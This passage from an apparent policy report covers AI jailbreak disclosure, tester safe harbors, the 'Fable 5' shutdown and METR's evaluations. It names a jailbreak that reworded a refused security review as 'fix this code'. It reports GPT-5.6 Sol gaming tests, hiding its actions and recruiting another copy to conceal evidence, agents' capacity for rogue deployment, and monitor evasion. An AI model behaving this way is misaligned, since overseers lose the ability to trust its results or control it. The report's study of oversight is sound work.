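Some secrecy is justified, because a working jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons is dangerous until the company blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and object mainly to secrecy that never ends. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would "sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

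Anthropic has a much more open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without an NDA, report it to other affected companies, and publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened this channel after the US government forced Fable 5 offline. But the channel pays nothing, and Anthropic itself has warned that without channels that pay well, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

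### Posting it in public

A public post reaches everyone at once, including attackers, so the company has no time to prepare. After Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and claimed to have gotten useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from the model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Readers can't tell from the screenshots alone who is right. If a post includes the full method, anyone can check later whether it still works. The weapons bounties don't allow that kind of check.

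### How software security handles the same problem

Software companies and security researchers argued for years about how to handle newly found flaws before settling on coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to the company, both sides keep it secret while the company writes a patch, and the finder can then publish. Since 1988 a neutral body, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports and arranged fixes among the affected companies.

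| | Software flaws | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Agreed in advance, usually 90 days | None in the weapons bounties; by agreement in Anthropic's cyber channel |
| Public identifier | A number in the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | Rare so far |
| Neutral coordinator | CERT/CC | CERT/CC, through a tool still at the demo stage |
| Severity score | A common industry scale | Company scales, plus a shared draft for cyber |
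| Repair | Usually a patch that removes the error | Often a filter that blocks most attempts |

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, the tool in the table, as a way to send one report to everyone who needs it. When it was released in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC's experts will review the reports they receive, contact affected developers where warranted, and issue CVE numbers.

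The deadlines, identifiers and coordinators used to handle software flaws could all work for AI with some changes, but the patch is harder to copy. A software patch usually removes the mistake that made an attack possible, whereas a jailbreak exploits a model's general ability to follow instructions, which the developer can't remove. The developer can train a filter on examples of the method, but a reworded version may still get through. A "fixed" jailbreak is therefore one that works less often, and someone has to measure how often it works again whenever the model or its filters change.

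Google argues that disclosure programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks because the problem needs "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Companies that host their own models also have an advantage over software makers because they can update the system for every user at once, but people using an open-weight model can keep the old version.

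Publishing the details of a jailbreak after a fix is also riskier than publishing those of a software flaw. The same prompts may work on another company's model, and instructions for a weapon stay dangerous even after the model that wrote them is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore let NDAs keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but allow testers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also allow testers to notify governments and other affected companies.

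Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading criteria and let testers appeal to an independent expert. They also want reporting channels to stay open all year, since some bounties run for only a month or two and cover one narrow kind of attack. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already have an agreement to share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and disclose how much they use it.

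A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse, similar to CERT/CC. It would grade reports on one scale, notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long each fix took. Those figures would probably be the most useful part for officials because they would show which companies leave known problems unfixed. But anyone who broke into the clearinghouse could take its entire large collection of working jailbreaks. It would also depend on companies choosing to take part, including those that don't currently accept jailbreak reports.

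### The legal risk to testers

Testers also have to consider what a company might do to them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the main AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of this research. The companies could close a researcher's account without explanation or appeal, or take legal action. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

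Much of this evidence comes from the researchers and their colleagues, who all chose to do safety research despite the rules. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leaves out anyone the rules scared off. They also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, so a ban was possible but not certain.

A lawsuit is probably less likely than a ban but would be much worse for the tester. In the United States, a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner allowed. It could also use section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers getting around technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unsettled how far either law applies to people who type unusual prompts into a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues point out that when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI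 argued that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

Some researchers propose that companies offer a legal and technical safe harbor, a promise to protect good-faith testers. Legally, a company would commit not to sue anyone who follows its disclosure rules. Technically, it would commit to make reasonable efforts not to penalise these testers' accounts, and to restore any it suspends by mistake. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), three of the same researchers made the case to US policymakers, arguing that Congress encourages protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

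A company's promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy concerns security flaws. A tester who gets a chatbot to explain nerve agents can't be sure the policy covers that work.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea. After seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. In January 2026 the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of authorisations and legal protections for AI testers. CyberScoop reports that the framework is meant to build on the Justice Department's policy and cover unintended behaviour in AI systems. It can protect testers only if the company whose system they test has adopted it. In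 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still warned that existing protections may not clearly cover jailbreaks.

### Would a safe harbor protect attackers?

Companies worry that an attacker caught asking about pathogens could claim to be a researcher, and that they would have to believe it. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, judged afterwards, not on what they called themselves. Someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. HackerOne gives research done for extortion as an example of bad faith.

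I find this reply convincing for lawsuits, where a court has time to examine the evidence. It is weaker for account bans, because the company has to act while the person is still using the model. If an impostor has already received instructions for a weapon, they will still have them even if someone later proves bad faith.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to protect researchers without also protecting attackers. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Each organisation would have its own access keys, so its requests could be traced. This would probably stop most impostors, but it would also exclude many hobbyists. Alternatively, the company could keep suspending people as it does now but offer an independent appeal. An appeal would do very little to protect attackers, so companies have less reason to refuse it.

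In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counts as good faith, which would let a company withdraw protection from a tester whose findings embarrassed it. HackerOne advises companies and testers to refer to common security research practice when they disagree.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Amazon's researchers found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Amazon didn't need a safe harbor, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and its chief executive could speak directly to the US treasury secretary.

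On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to contact Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials.

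At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing export controls on both models. The company now needed government approval to give access to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. President Trump had approved the restriction, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

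The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours, starting early on Friday, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

It is also unclear why Amazon was testing the model. Fortune (2026) notes that the company may have acted on its own, but an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the same method, but it could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Anthropic said that officials had never raised this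 suspicion with the company, and that it blocks access from China.

Some critics suspected political motives. Anthropic was already in court with the administration, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about military uses of its models. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner questions whether "objective national security concerns" drove the decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the Amazon report may have been only part of the reason for the order.

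Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems. The matter ended without a court ruling. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but the first talks reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about two and a half weeks offline, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) also reports.

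### How serious was the jailbreak?

Most people who argued about Amazon's report had not read it. Anthropic gave a copy to Moussouris, who read it and writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have done so. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

By Moussouris's account, the researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues". It complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and after several manual steps they had scripts that tested whether the repairs worked. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

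Anthropic took much the same view. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, said that the method had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that three less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

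The exploit code makes the case a little less clear than Moussouris suggests, because a script may test a repair by attempting the attack. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists fixing known flaws as harmless and developing exploits as something it expects to block, so it is hard to say which category such a script belongs in.

Still, if eight other models could write the same code, Amazon's method gave an attacker almost nothing new. Officials said the method had unlocked dangerous abilities, and one told Axios that other models didn't reach the level of Mythos. That is a reason to worry about jailbreaks of Fable 5 in general, but it doesn't show that this one unlocked any Mythos-level ability. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result, so an independent repeat would be useful.

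Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why one narrow jailbreak justified taking the model offline.

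### What officials need to judge a single report

Anthropic's draft severity scale, drawn up with Amazon and others after the shutdown, is a useful starting point. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and scores a cyber jailbreak on four things:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
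- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is classified as only informational. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably get that classification, however easy it was to use.

To score a report, officials need the exact prompts and answers so they can run the prompts again on the same model and on its competitors. They also need to know how often the method failed and whether it works on other tasks, and they need an expert chosen by neither the company nor the person who reported the jailbreak. On 12 June the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order and had checked that other public models could do the same things, but the letter gave no details of the security concern. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards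 before launch and could probably have tried Amazon's prompts on a few other models within a day or two.

A weakness of the first criterion is that the comparison changes as other models improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then, before any other tool could, would have scored highly, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero. This is reasonable for a single jailbreak, but if several companies release equally capable models with weak safeguards, each can point to the others and call its own jailbreaks minor.

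Rerunning the prompts also can't show whether someone has already used the method, which was the issue in the allegation about China. Evidence of past use would mostly be in Anthropic's records. The company requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so a report that arrives after that period may be much harder to check.

Since the shutdown, Anthropic has promised to give US government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It has also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its fixes with them for testing. These promises should leave the government better prepared for the next report than it was for Amazon's, but they are voluntary, and Anthropic will decide which jailbreaks are significant.

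## How does METR examine a company's models, and how independent is it?

Amazon could test Fable 5 without asking Anthropic, but outsiders need a company's agreement to examine models it uses only in-house. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to let METR examine theirs.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests for AI models, and she expected to be a more effective critic from outside. She set up ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, run by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI employee. The team became a separate nonprofit in December 2023 and took the name METR.

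METR published its first results, on GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023. It later wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It had worked under an NDA and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. OpenAI also hadn't given METR the final version of GPT-4 or let it fine-tune (further train) the model, so METR could have missed abilities in the released version.

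### Testing, reviewing and investigating

METR's oldest kind of work is testing models. It lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026. Twelve were written in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and involved no company. A test can show roughly what a model can do on a set of tasks, but much less about what the developer's staff use the model for or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

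METR also reviews risk reports that companies write about themselves. To review one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR had a version that included five passages withheld from the public, along with a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). With this material, a reviewer can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether the withheld passages affect them, but can't easily discover an incident that the company left out of both versions.

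In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates*, an index of its publications, records that an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they focused on one week, 7 to 13 July.

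This kind of investigation can establish what happened in a particular incident or show that a particular safeguard fails. Investigators can also follow up on surprises, which a reviewer with a fixed set of documents can't do. But investigators who spend six days mostly on one week of activity can't tell how many similar incidents happened in other weeks.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combined several of these methods. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents running on these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down.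 No single company could have written the report, because none has this kind of access to the other three.

### The time horizon

METR is best known for a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the hours are an estimate of the time a person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster.

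To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It records how often the model completes each one and then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

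1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. With a horizon of 10 hours and β = 1, for example, the model would complete about 91% of one-hour tasks and 20% of forty-hour tasks.

The estimate is most reliable when the horizon lies well within the range of task lengths, because METR can then see the success rate fall from high to low as the tasks get longer. Most of the tasks behind the original calculations take people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), and frontier models could already complete many of them a year ago. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data, and a small change in the success rate can then move the estimate by days or weeks.

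### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its agent software and updated its answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report.

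GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would grade it on. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

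METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how the same test can produce such different results. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 60, fails honestly in 7 and cheats in 33. If β is 1, the horizon is eight hours multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures. Counting the cheating as failure gives a ratio of 60 to 40 and a horizon of 12 hours. Leaving it out gives 60 to 7, or about 69 hours, and counting it as success gives 93 to 7, or about 106 hours. METR's real calculation uses tasks of many lengths, but the effect is similar. When a model rarely fails honestly,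 the result depends mostly on how METR scores the cheating.

There is no obviously correct way to score attempts in which a model cheats. The usual rule counts them as failures, which may understate the model's ability because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding holes in a test, which is a worrying skill but a different one from writing software. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

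METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores. The conclusion is plausible, since a sudden leap would probably have shown up in those scores too. But the scores came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation, and the trend is least useful as evidence when a model departs from it, which is the case that matters most.

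METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had told it about internal incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR reasoned that a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably catch worse ones too. It named OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" as one of the good signs.

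This is less reassuring because OpenAI still hadn't noticed the week-old Medicare breach when METR published its summary. But the breach turned up in a review of training and testing runs, which OpenAI may have monitored less closely than its staff's everyday use of models. METR also warned that if future models misbehave less, they may have learned to avoid detection, and that nobody can rule this out by testing a model before release. To do so, an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Because OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the summary, METR cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

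### How access changes what an evaluator finds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a company can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. It then proposes three overall levels of access and matches them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

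| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

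By these definitions, METR had only black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, although it received more than minimal information. The extra access probably affected its findings. With the railfree version, refusals were less likely to hide what the model could do. Seeing the chain of thought helps expose cheating. In experiments by METR in 2025, automated monitors that could read a model's reasoning were highly effective at catching hidden work if the model needed to reason to do it. The model nearly always wrote down its plan for evading the monitor. An evaluator that saw only final answers might have missed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, counted it as success, and reported a much longer horizon.

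Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, where an evaluator misses a dangerous ability that a model has. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that testers who can see a model's internal activity attack it more effectively than testers who can only send it requests. More time and context also reduce false positives, because evaluators can rerun a test that gave a strange result before they report it. But UK AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When an evaluator reports that it "found no evidence" of an ability, officials should first ask what the evaluator could see and how long it had.

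Companies have reason to hesitate before giving outside testers this access. Someone who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to get around those filters, and even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and reading rooms for sensitive documents. They acknowledge that setting these up takes staff time, which companies may be short of just before a release.

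### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given METR much broader access than this. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026) explains that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend). METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to some redactions.

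Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. Excluding customer data protects people who never agreed to an audit, and it shouldn't much affect a team that mainly studies what a company's own agents do. Excluding privileged information could matter more, because if a company asks its lawyers to direct the review of a serious incident, parts of that review may become privileged.

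Architecture is the most awkward of the three. In November 2025, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, partly because OpenAI had made no "risk-critical changes" to the architecture. A new design could, for example, let a model do more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read, which would make monitoring its chain of thought much less useful. METR's team at Anthropic might notice the effects of such a change but could not look up the cause.

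Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it, whereas a bank examiner answers to a regulator and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave.

The day before the announcement, METR had published its own proposal for how developers should treat evaluators. METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees may know things the company hasn't written down, such as that a team skipped a test or that a monitor was switched off for a week, and they may not want to say so in front of a manager. Letting employees talk to METR as they would to a colleague helps, but it is weaker than a guarantee that nobody will ask them afterwards what they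 said.

Events at OpenAI that month show why employees might want such a guarantee. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If that is true, evaluators' interviews with employees will be less useful.

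OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will begin by assessing misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall far short of employee-level access because they are short pilots that exclude the company's Slack messages and limit whom the evaluators can talk to. "Embedded" may therefore not mean the same thing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

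### Money, staff and goodwill

METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, from individuals, and from UK AISI. It also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, it raised around $71 million in commitments. METR does not charge developers, so none of them can threaten to cut its budget. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

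However, developers do give METR free use of their models, and testing requires a lot of use. METR could presumably pay for some of it with its $71 million in funding commitments, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model, or to a version without safeguards, at any price.

Not everyone thinks refusing fees is the best answer. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as evaluators in more established industries do. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable to support a large field, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. This would make an evaluator's income depend less on any one company's approval. But the plan would start the fund through the companies' own Frontier Model Forum, so the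 industry would still control the money.

METR is also connected to AI companies through its staff. Barnes and Tom Cunningham, an economist who joined METR in 2025, came from OpenAI, and other METR employees used to work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that some of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement with many supporters in AI safety. It also reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

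Sacks's concern is reasonable, although he speaks for an administration that has been in court with Anthropic. People who have worked together may give each other the benefit of the doubt, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to soften criticism of it. But few people without industry experience would know where to look in a developer's systems. An evaluation organization that excluded everyone from the industry would be more independent but probably much less competent.

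The most serious of these problems is probably that companies choose who examines them. Experts raised this with Reuters, and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September doesn't seem to change it, since it only encourages them to partner with an independent auditor or evaluator. A company could get a more favorable report, without bribing anyone or editing the text, by picking a more lenient evaluator the next year.

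In the Frontier Risk Report, METR writes that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this influenced the design of the exercise and smaller judgment calls. Companies could withdraw at any point before approving the use of their non-public information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. METR set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

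METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out claims one can't defend is good practice. The lack of comparisons between companies is harder for officials to accept. If one of the four companies monitored its agents much less well than the others, a regulator would want to know which. FAR.AI could rank companies by name partly because it tested public models, whereas METR would have been ranking companies whose cooperation it needed for the next report.

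METR has more bargaining power than it did in the spring, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised since September to embed evaluators and they have few credible organisations to choose from. A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," which was probably true in the spring. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

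### How far do the rules on conflicts help?

METR's main formal reply to concerns about its independence is its conflict-of-interest policy, which commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing any others in its reports on companies. Together with the ban on donations from company employees, this deals fairly well with money and personal interests. The Frontier Risk Report's account of its own compromises is also a good example of disclosure, because readers can use it to discount particular findings. But disclosure doesn't remove METR's dependence on access, and readers still can't tell, for example, what the comparisons METR avoided would have shown.

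The other reply is AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that covers independence, access and transparency. It addresses access more directly than a conflict-of-interest policy can, because its "minimum operating conditions" include enough technical access for evaluators to do the assessment they were meant to do. An evaluator can cite the standard when a company offers too little access, and an official can use it to ask why an evaluation fell short.

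Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1 doesn't describe concretely when each form of access is necessary, which leaves room for argument about what is "sufficient". METR's staff also helped write the standard, so METR's compliance with it would be weaker evidence than compliance with someone else's standard. And a standard can't compel a company to admit an evaluator, or to invite back one that embarrassed it. That would take a law, or a body independent of the company to assign evaluators.

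### Capacity and security

METR is small, and even a fully independent evaluator needs enough people. It had 20 employees in 2024 and now lists over two dozen technical staff, so six people at Anthropic are a considerable share of the organisation. It has also agreed to work at OpenAI. Money seems to be less of a constraint than it was. In late 2025 METR sought about $5 million for each of three research programmes, and it has since raised several times that total. But it competes for people with some of the richest companies in the world, and it advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

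METR's tests also become less useful as models improve. Models can do so many of the old tasks that METR has been building longer ones, which are slow and expensive to make. A skilled person has to do each task to establish how long it takes. In a hypothetical case, if three experts at $100 an hour each spent a month (160 hours) on a single task, that task would cost $48,000 before any model had tried it, and a useful test needs dozens of tasks. The cost rises with the length of the tasks, which has to increase as models become more capable. Each new task also needs protection against models that look for the answer key.

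This may be why METR currently proposes to analyse developers' internal incidents, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research, rather than to measure time horizons. METR can't answer most of these questions with longer coding tasks, and all of them require more access.

Giving an evaluator more access makes it a more attractive target for thieves. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and limits who can see the most sensitive material. Attackers targeted METR twice in 2026.

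In March a researcher who had no access to sensitive data ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app that controlled them, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key (the credential that lets software use a developer's models). The agent complied, and the attacker spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key worked only for public models. METR (2026) explains that the spending went unnoticed because it was used to heavy usage and odd error messages, and because the credits were free, so there was no bill to check.

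The May incident was potentially more serious. METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to probe its public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished evaluation data, and someone had mistakenly put data from sensitive models into it. METR took the service down during the attack but restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher found the flaw, reported it privately and received a bounty.

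METR and its security consultants believe that the attackers saw no sensitive information in either case. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending. METR deserves credit for publishing the details, though it first shared the post with several AI companies and made minor wording changes after their comments.

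A developer that wants to refuse access can now cite these incidents, and the objection is partly valid. It applies much more to data sent outside the company than to an evaluator who works in the developer's office on its computers, as METR's team at Anthropic does. Working on site lowers the risk of a leak, but it also leaves the company under examination in control of much of the evidence.

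## Where have outside reviews disagreed with company reports?

METR has published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. It has generally agreed with the company that the risk was low, but has often disputed the company's reasons. For most of these reviews, METR could read material that Anthropic withheld from the public, so the reviews give some idea of how a company's published account compares with what it knows.

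### A survey of sixteen employees

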